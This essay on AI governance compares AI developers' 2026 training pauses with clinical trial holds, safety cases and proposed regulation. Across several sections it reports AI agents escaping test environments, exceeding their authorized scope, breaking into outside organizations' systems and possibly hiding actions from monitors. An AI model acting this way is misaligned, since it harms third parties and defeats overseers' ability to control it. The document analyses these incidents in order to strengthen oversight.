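| July to August 28 | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Risky research tasks; reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Security and safety requirements written after the incident | Outside groups investigated the incident |
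| From August 7 | Astra might have reached "Critical" | OpenAI, under its framework | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Compliance with the rules | None reported |
| Summer, disclosed August 31 | Two incidents reported in late July | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | None reported | METR to review the incidents |
| September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | Training and other use of its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | None reported before the restart |
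| Reported September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | OpenAI | Planned October release | OpenAI's safety standards | None reported |
| Reported in November | No incident reported | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | None reported | None reported |
| November to at least January 2027 | None; a precaution | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | METR has access but no stated power over the restart |

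OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest of these pauses. The company withdrew internal access to a model that worked on tasks for long periods, because it was failing in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. A replay is safer than repeating a patient's reaction to a treatment, but it only covers failures the developer already knows about, and in this case OpenAI itself judged the remaining ones to be of low severity.

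After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which tasks could resume, much as the FDA can lift part of a clinical hold, and gave priority to safety and alignment work. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by whatever it monitors. On August 28 the company restarted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

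Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In an August 31 post, it said it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

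OpenAI paused again on September 20, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider reports that another model, which was monitoring the training, detected the incident. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also mentions recent reports of OpenAI agents exceeding their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard.

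During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training on October 1.

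With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI held back a release rather than a training run. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision on September 28. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the model as an example of one held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Using the model inside the company still carried risks, so safeguards had to work there too.

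Anthropic's delay of initial training is the clearest precaution in the table. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

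### Which rules existed beforehand

The August pause on Astra had the clearest trigger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing framework required the slowdown. The other pauses seem to have been decisions made at the time. By September, OpenAI had its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, which could justify stopping the affected run, but the company went further and stopped nearly all use of its most capable models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

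The restart conditions were weaker than the triggers. For Astra, the framework set the general standard that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote its detailed security requirements after the Hugging Face incident and decided for itself when it had met them. Anthropic's stated condition for January is that it be satisfied with its own progress, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had restarted too soon.

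Medicine doesn't have a complete list of restart criteria in advance either. Nobody running the AstraZeneca trials had specified what they would need to learn about a case of transverse myelitis before resuming, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for writing detailed requirements only after an unfamiliar kind of failure. Unlike OpenAI, though, a drug company has to persuade someone else that it has solved the problem. In Britain, an independent committee and a regulator both reviewed the evidence before vaccinations resumed.

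There is no sign that an outsider certified OpenAI's safeguards before either of its main restarts. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported what had happened, but did not certify the new safeguards. On October 9, more than a week after the second restart, OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI published its detailed account of the September security work, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, which was 22 days after training had resumed.

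The day before that account appeared, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities from a separate pilot review of OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The findings show why a company's assurance that it has fixed a problem is weaker evidence than an outsider's test of the fix, though they don't show that the October restart was unsafe.

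Notice to the people affected has been uneven too. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, four days before OpenAI, according to its technical report, found that its agents were probably responsible. A trial sponsor has its participants' names, but an AI developer may first have to discover whose systems its agents entered, so it needs complete records of their activity. Helping those organizations find and repair the damage would be the counterpart of medical care for trial participants.

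The length of a pause is weak evidence of whether the restart was sound. The British vaccine trials resumed after six days with outside review, while OpenAI took eleven days to restart with no reported outside review. An outside reviewer who already knows the systems might add only a few days to a pause.

### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

On September 28, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more systematic standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says developers should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation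 or nuclear power.

The argument has to cover how training discourages misbehavior, how the environment contains the model and how monitors would catch a failure. 卜 describes the proposed review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

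The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case. Suppose a case depends on the claim that agents can't reach the internet. If an agent does reach it, that part of the argument has failed, even if the agent did no damage. The developer would then have to repair the argument as well as the software, which might mean explaining why its tests missed the route. Used this way, a safety case would give the developer a written restart condition before anything went wrong, which clinical trials usually lack.

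It would still be weaker than a clinical hold because everyone with a veto works for the developer. Auditors and internal bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the case, but the guidelines, as 卜 describes them, don't require their approval. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, so they would not have governed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

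A dissent report also needs authors who feel free to write it. Within days of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case program, and two other safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge that dispute, but even a justified dismissal could make the next author more cautious. An outside author would have less to fear, and OpenAI said in November that the work of its embedded evaluators would complement its safety cases.

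OpenAI already has a system, Control Room, that could enforce a requirement for outside approval. It gives each research task an identifier and checks for permission before a model produces output. The Insider reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a task. If Control Room fails, the system blocks requests until it recovers, a rule that already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced it. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. OpenAI could also require an outsider's approval before some of those tasks resume, and the software would then block them until that approval was given.

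Requiring outside approval after every pause could discourage developers from pausing. A company might not stop a run for an afternoon to investigate a strange log entry if it needed someone else's permission to continue. In clinical trials, sponsors can usually lift their own voluntary pauses, which partly avoids this problem. AI developers could similarly be allowed to end brief precautionary pauses themselves, but required to get outside approval to restart after a model has crossed a capability threshold or gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems.

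## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

An outsider who has to approve a restart needs something to compare the results with. In a trial, that is the control arm. The board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial could learn little from the deaths on the active drugs until it compared them with the deaths on placebo. A developer can't release a model into one copy of the world, withhold it from another, and compare the number of disasters in each. Other differences are even harder to fix, because they involve rivals' actions, irreversible effects, and who has the power to refuse.

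### Judging a model without a control arm

Medicine sometimes uses single-arm trials, in which everyone gets the treatment and there is no control arm. The FDA approved the cancer drug larotrectinib in 2018 because tumors had shrunk substantially in 75% of the first 55 patients. Tumors of that kind almost never shrink by themselves, so the drug was the only plausible cause. The same reasoning works for AI when a model does something that would hardly ever happen otherwise. For example, people could tell without a control arm that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board.

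If the outcome would often have happened anyway, researchers can use historical controls, which are records of earlier patients, but these are risky. In the Boston ECMO trial, older records made conventional care for newborns look worse than it was. The same mistake happened on a much larger scale with breast cancer. In the 1980s and 1990s, women who had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant seemed to live much longer than earlier patients, partly because doctors chose women who were fit enough to survive the treatment. Tens of thousands of women received it. In 2000, Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues published a randomized trial in women whose cancer had spread. After three years, 32% of those assigned to a transplant were alive, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy.

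A regulator who compared computer break-ins before and after a model's release would face the same difficulty. A 30% rise might be due to the model, better detection or a new criminal gang.

Developers do have one good comparison, the previous model. Testers can run it again today on the same tasks and with the same tools, which is impossible with a historical control. But a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual change. If each version is 10% more useful to attackers than the last, the eighth successor is more than twice as useful as the original. Developers can avoid this by using a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses for its biological threshold.

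A developer could also give a new model to a random half of its customers first. That would show whether the model puts more errors into those customers' software. It would show little about cyberattacks, because the victims could be anyone, so the harm would fall on both halves alike. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, since a vaccinated person also protects the neighbors, and they sometimes deal with it by randomizing whole villages. Randomizing closed company networks might work for some AI harms, but for harms that spread across the whole internet, there is no separate network to use as a control.

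In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that drug regulators prepare to accept synthetic control arms, which are comparison groups built from existing data. This method needs records of many similar patients, but AI developers have no records of similar worlds to compare with ours. Their substitutes for a control group can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and how much more of it than the previous model had, but not whether the public would have been safer if the developer had waited.

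### What rivals do when one developer stops

When one company stops a trial, its competitors may keep testing similar drugs. After Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib in 2006, Roche, Eli Lilly and Merck went on to test drugs of the same type in large trials. But they knew that torcetrapib had raised blood pressure and could check their own drugs for the same effect. Each trial had a monitoring board, and no company could sell its drug without approval. Roche and Lilly ended their trials for futility. Merck's trial found a modest benefit in 2017, and the company decided not to apply for approval. Pfizer lost a product by stopping, but its decision didn't put other companies' patients at greater risk.

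The case against a unilateral pause in AI, which Anthropic made when it dropped its commitment to pause, is that it might. A less careful rival would soon reach the same ability, and the developer that stopped could lose its customers and its best researchers in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company pausing alone could lose years of work without making the world any safer, and that countries are in the same position. The first reactions of governments to Amodei's September call for a slowdown support this. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* portrayed the proposal as a way to hold China back. (The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.)

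If one developer pauses alone, how long this delays the frontier depends on the developer's lead. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and pauses for P months while the others continue at the same speed. Any given ability then first appears later by P or L months, whichever is smaller. With a three-month lead, a two-month pause delays the frontier by two months, while a nine-month pause delays it by only three and leaves the developer six months behind.

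Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If that is right, a pause by the leader alone stops being useful after a few months, but a pause by all the US developers could stay useful for six months or more. These estimates could be too low, because rivals that copy the leader's published work would slow down with it, or too high, because rivals that saw a chance to take the lead might speed up.

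The value of a pause depends on what researchers can learn during it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so a month of research should teach them more now than it would have then.

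A pause also prevents the developer's own accidents. When OpenAI cut its models off from the internet in September, their chance of breaking into more outside systems fell, regardless of what Google or Anthropic was doing. The argument from competition is much weaker for a fault in one company's training than for an ability that every developer will soon have.

The evidence on whether a pause encourages others to pause is mixed. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Amodei says he asks recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and November 18, and *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also continued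 to release advanced models. Rivals seem readier to copy a measure if it doesn't slow them down much. An explicit agreement to slow down might also break the law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

People may oppose a pause because rivals might not join it, or because they want development to continue even if rivals did. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the disagreement is about whether a deal is possible, but if he wouldn't, no verification scheme or treaty would change his mind.

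### No fixed end, and no way to recall weights

A conventional trial ends with a last patient and a final analysis, but AI development has no equivalent endpoint. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly and that future models may learn continually. A rule about "the model" may therefore apply to something that keeps changing. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its internal procedures and every model it builds.

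Medicine's platform trials, which also have no fixed end, offer a partial answer. STAMPEDE, a British trial of prostate cancer treatments, began in 2005 and enrolled patients for well over a decade. Researchers added new treatments as others finished or were dropped for futility, and each comparison had its own endpoint and stopping boundaries. A developer could treat each major training run like one of those comparisons, with its own tests and planned end, while outside oversight of the company continued across runs. The developer would still need a rule for adding up small updates, as with the waiting period between models.

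An AI model whose weights have been published is harder to withdraw than a drug. Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and a developer can switch off an online service, but it can't take back weights it has published. Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards with little computing power. Monitoring is also harder. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a developer can't report incidents it can't see, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an openly available model has no company where a supervisor could be placed. Theft of the weights would have the same consequences as publication.

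The nearest medical parallel may be the oral polio vaccine, which contains live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children can spread the virus to other people, and where few are vaccinated, it can regain the ability to paralyze. In April 2016, more than 150 countries and territories stopped using the type 2 strain within about two weeks. By then, viruses descended from that strain were already circulating in some places, and they have since paralyzed thousands of children.

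Developers would do best to treat publishing weights as a separate decision, with a stricter boundary than for an online service. A developer could first offer the model as a service, which it could still withdraw, for long enough to find problems. This has a drawback, because open models help researchers and smaller companies. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of the open models then at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risk, though he expected this could change.

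### Time to build and time to check

Unlike drugs, AI models increasingly help to design their successors and prepare the data that reviewers rely on. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, and Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If development speeds up more than evaluation, each model will be out of date before anyone has finished evaluating it.

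Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for every generation of models. The first, the time to build, runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second, the time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. The review must cover the system's new abilities, the tasks for which people should stop trusting it, and any behavior nobody can yet explain. The researchers avoid the phrase "time to understand" because understanding may never be complete.

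Suppose a developer builds a new generation every eight weeks, and one outside team needs nine weeks to review each. The team falls another week behind with each generation, and by the time it finishes reviewing the eighth, in week 80, the developer has finished the tenth. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a week after the next generation was ready.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean the unresolved findings that a developer carries from one generation into the next. They consider it more important than the ratio between checking time and building time. They see no reason in principle why checking must take less time than building, or why control is lost when the two are equal. The length of a review does not determine its quality, so they want each developer to publish, along with the two times, a rule for what must be complete before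 the next major step. A developer could do this alone, but a binding obligation to stop would have to wait for the contract they propose among several developers.

They also expect developers to manipulate the numbers. A company could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finished on time. They propose that an outside supervisor keep both clocks and the raw logs, and that developers publish their definitions until such a supervisor exists. They cite the two months OpenAI took to understand its agents' unauthorized traffic as a delay worth recording, but not as evidence of how long checking normally takes.

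AI could speed up checking as well as development, and reviewers probably can't keep pace for long without it. But a model that helps check its successor may share the successor's faults, or may have been trained by the developer under review. Measuring the time reviewers take wouldn't reveal these problems, since a sudden drop could mean either that they had better tools or that they had stopped looking closely.

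### Why sponsors follow their monitoring boards

Sponsors usually take their board's advice because ignoring it could hurt them far more than stopping would. US law prohibits shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. Trials depend on an exemption, which FDA can suspend with a clinical hold. A sponsor that continued despite its board's warning would later have to show FDA the deaths that prompted the warning when it asked for approval. FDA can also bar an investigator from testing drugs or ask a federal court to order a company to stop.

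Ethics committees can suspend a trial at the hospitals they oversee. Injured participants can sue, and a letter from the sponsor rejecting its board's advice would be damaging evidence. Federal officials can also punish a whole institution. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, they suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

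A frontier developer that overrides its evaluators risks much less than a trial sponsor that overrides its monitoring board. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions, and gives the state no power to block a model. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for that law separate from its main safety policy, and he worries that developers will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real".

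The federal government has had to rely on persuasion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the White House asked Anthropic in 2026 not to widen access to its Mythos model. The White House had no specific legal authority to do so and no stated threshold. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with the government. Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

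The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't approve models before they go on sale, and its power over the European market is of limited use against a model that a company in California is still training or using only internally. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

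### Who could block a model under the new proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic published rival proposals for federal law within eight days of each other in June 2026. OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI didn't finish by a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

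Khan sees some merit in this, because no single government official could keep a company from reaching its customers. But she calls the arrangement a government testing team with a disclosure requirement, not a gate. Liability and disclosure may be enough for most harms, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest, and she suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

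American drug law once had a similar default. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that the law of 1938 gave FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects abroad. Congress then changed the law so that FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. FDA still uses the older kind of default for new trials, which may begin after 30 days unless FDA objects. But a trial exposes a limited number of people, whereas OpenAI's rule would cover release to the public.

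Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Because Anthropic's wording is "block or deter", a law based on it might rely on fines instead of a prohibition.

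Amodei's November principles go further. They would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The same article reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

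| Law or proposal | Who examines the model or drug | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | FDA, using the sponsor's trials | FDA, both during trials and before sale |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission may run its own tests | The Commission, within the EU market, but without advance approval |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer | Nobody |
| OpenAI's proposal, June 2026 | CAISI | Nobody |
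| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Qualified independent evaluators | The government, at deployment |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | The government |

### The debate over an FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* describes how advance approval could work, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run, and would have to submit a timeline, its estimates of the model's abilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could deploy it. Control has to begin before training because a company could otherwise use an unapproved model internally, or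 thieves could steal it.

The main scholarly treatment is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?*, also from 2024, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. They give four reasons:

- It is hard to say what the regulated product is.
- Nobody can list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are.
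- The risks can spread beyond the people who use the product.
- Different companies may build, modify and deploy the same model.

They don't rule approval out, and they think better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

Ball's idea of regulating the company would help with the first problem, and with part of the fourth when one company does most of the work. The second problem is the most serious. The FDA can demand proof that a heart drug reduces deaths because everyone knows what to count. An AI regulator could test for the four dangers on Anthropic's list, assuming the model didn't recognize the tests, but its approval wouldn't rule out a fifth danger that nobody had thought of. *Certified Safe* concedes much of this, since its list of obstacles includes writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments to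 test them.

Critics also fear that the companies would capture the regulator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video startup, made much the same accusation in November, according to Freedom Bunker, and complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. This complaint is a little unfair, because Amodei's June essay asks for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, though it gives few details.

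Anthropic's revenue threshold would spare most startups, but it wouldn't stop large developers from influencing their own regulator. Khan thinks they would do so mainly through measurement. Whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop such methods together with the developers. Khan would let companies contribute but have the government publish the methods and make the final decisions. Even aviation regulation, which Amodei and *Certified Safe* praise, can go wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA let Boeing help check. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

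The objection about delay is easier to answer. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and a frontier model would be long obsolete by then. But most of those years go to running trials. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, and many AI evaluations take days or weeks. An AI regulator's speed would depend largely on its staff. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies only about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with the developers for the same experts.

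Ball doubts that any central agency could adapt fast enough. He would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they accepted oversight from a government-authorized private body of their choice. Amodei and thezvi both oppose weakening liability. This protection might attract more developers to oversight, but it would also remove one of the threats that make drug companies listen to their boards.

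Foreign competition limits an approval regime less than it limits a voluntary pause. A foreign drug company must satisfy the FDA before it can sell in the United States, and a foreign AI service could face the same condition. However, no regulator could control training abroad or stop people from downloading published weights. A law would also bind every American developer, so none could overtake another by ignoring a halt. The time available for a halt would then depend on the American lead over China, which Amodei estimates at perhaps six to 12 months, rather than on the few months between one American developer and the next.

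## A sample stopping charter for a training run

A developer can write and publish a stopping charter without waiting for a law. The hypothetical charter below covers a run that trains a model to carry out long tasks with software tools. The board reviews the run six times: once after initial training, four times during reinforcement learning, and once before wide internal use. Each review includes 300 test episodes. In an episode, the model does one task in an isolated environment where it could exceed its authority, for example by using a password it finds but has no permission to use.

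| Clause | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The charter covers one training run, internal use of its checkpoints, and any other training that uses their output. | A model can do damage or pass on its faults long before its release. |
| Endpoint | The board counts serious unauthorized actions, in which the model evades a technical restriction, enters a system outside its task or falsifies its records. Blocked attempts count. Two reviewers who don't know the running total classify each case. | A definition written in advance is harder to bend after an unwelcome result. |
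| Data access | The board's own analyst chooses the episodes, hides them from the developer and receives every transcript. The board can order more tests without giving a reason. | A developer that chose the episodes could train on them or leave out the awkward ones. |
| Board | An outside body appoints five members, including a statistician and a security specialist. They receive a fixed fee and own no stock in the developer. | Members who gain nothing from continuing are freer to recommend a pause. |
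| Pause rule | Training pauses automatically if two or more of the 300 episodes show a serious unauthorized action, or if one such action anywhere reaches another organization's systems. Staff report any other serious action to the board within 24 hours, and the board holds an extra review. The board can also pause the run on its own judgment, and any technical employee can halt it for a day. | Nobody should have to win an argument while the model keeps training. |
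| Override | The chief executive can restart the run against the board's advice, but only seven days after publishing the result, the advice and the reasons for rejecting it. | Critics can then respond while the decision can still change. |
| Restart | The developer explains the cause in writing, the model completes 300 new episodes without a serious unauthorized action, and the board approves. The developer gets two attempts at the test. | With unlimited attempts, a dangerous model would eventually pass by luck. |
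| Publication | The developer publishes the charter before the run, and every result, pause and amendment within 30 days. It can withhold security details for a stated period. | Outsiders can't notice a missing test or a changed rule without a complete record. |

The pause rule follows a pattern from early vaccine trials, which often stop for one very grave event or two less grave ones. In *A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study*, a trial of a DNA vaccine against COVID-19, vaccination stops for a full safety review after one grade 4 (life-threatening) reaction that the vaccine may have caused, or after two people have grade 3 (severe) ones. An HIV vaccine trial, *Safety and Immunogenicity Study of Multiclade HIV-1 Adenoviral Vector Vaccine*, stopped automatically only for grade 4 reactions that the vaccine had probably or definitely caused. Reactions that were less severe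 or less clearly caused by the vaccine went immediately to the monitoring board.

At least one trial of an AI system has a similar rule. *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* is a protocol for testing an AI coach on anxious athletes. Two alerts at level 3 of its warning scale, or one suicide attempt, suspend all sessions, and a university ethics board must give approval before enrollment resumes. This small four-week study thus requires outside approval to restart, and no one reported such a requirement for OpenAI's much larger restarts in 2026.

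The power of individual employees to halt the run comes from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people in all cognitive areas. The proposal would let any technical employee stop a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that someone could use this power for sabotage. The charter's one-day limit would let a saboteur delay the run for longer, but it gives honest employees time to read the logs. Software can cover the hours when nobody is watching. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for a run to pause automatically if nobody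 acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The charter counts blocked attempts because thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, makes a good case that an incident begins with the model's intent or attempt, even if something stops it from succeeding. If only successes counted, a developer could lower the total by improving its safeguards while the model kept trying just as often. But reviewers must infer the model's intent from a transcript, and they will sometimes disagree. They also need transcripts that the model can't alter, for which OpenAI's guidelines suggest write-once storage, the Indian Express reports.

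The board needs its own power to pause because the numerical rule won't cover everything. In *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors*, an HIV vaccine trial, vaccinations paused twice although no result had met the criteria for a pause. One pause followed a safety committee's recommendation and lasted 6 to 34 days, depending on the site, while staff updated consent forms to mention skin reactions.

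### How the pause rule behaves

Before adopting a rule, its designers should calculate how often it would pause good and bad models. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends asking doctors for the highest acceptable toxicity rate and a clearly unacceptable one, such as 20% and 40%. Trial designers then adjust the rule until it rarely stops a treatment with the first rate and usually stops one with the second. For the charter, suppose that a serious unauthorized action in 0.1% of episodes is acceptable during a monitored training run and that 1% is unacceptable.

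If such actions are rare and the episodes are independent, the number in a review approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean, λ, is the number of episodes times the true rate. The chance of no serious actions is e^−λ and the chance of exactly one is λe^−λ, so the chance of two or more is

1 − e^−λ(1 + λ).

At a true rate of 1%, λ is 300 × 0.01 = 3, and the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.0498 × 4, or about 80%. At a rate of 0.1%, λ is 0.3, and the chance is 1 − 0.741 × 1.3, or about 4%. Over six reviews, a model with the acceptable rate of 0.1% has about a 20% chance of at least one pause (1 − 0.963⁶).

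| True rate | Expected serious actions in 300 episodes | Chance of a pause at a given review | Chance of at least one pause in six reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 23% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 44% | 97% |
| 1% | 3 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 6 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Some trial protocols publish a table like this. *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal*, a protocol for taking patients off a drug for a rare kidney disease, gives a 10% chance of stopping for harm if the true rate of serious events is 6%, 44% if it is 12%, and 98% if it is 30%. Readers can see from these figures what the rule is likely to miss, which they can't do with a frontier safety policy that states only a threshold.

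The last column of the charter's table assumes that the rate stays the same throughout the run. If a model starts to misbehave after the fifth review, only the last review can catch it, and at a rate of 1% that review misses it 20% of the time. The last review should therefore be larger than the others.

The calculation also depends on the episodes being independent. Suppose the analyst builds 30 scenarios and runs ten near-copies of each. If a model with a 1% failure rate fails either all ten copies of a scenario or none, the chance of a pause is only 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The board's analyst should write more scenarios instead of repeating a few.

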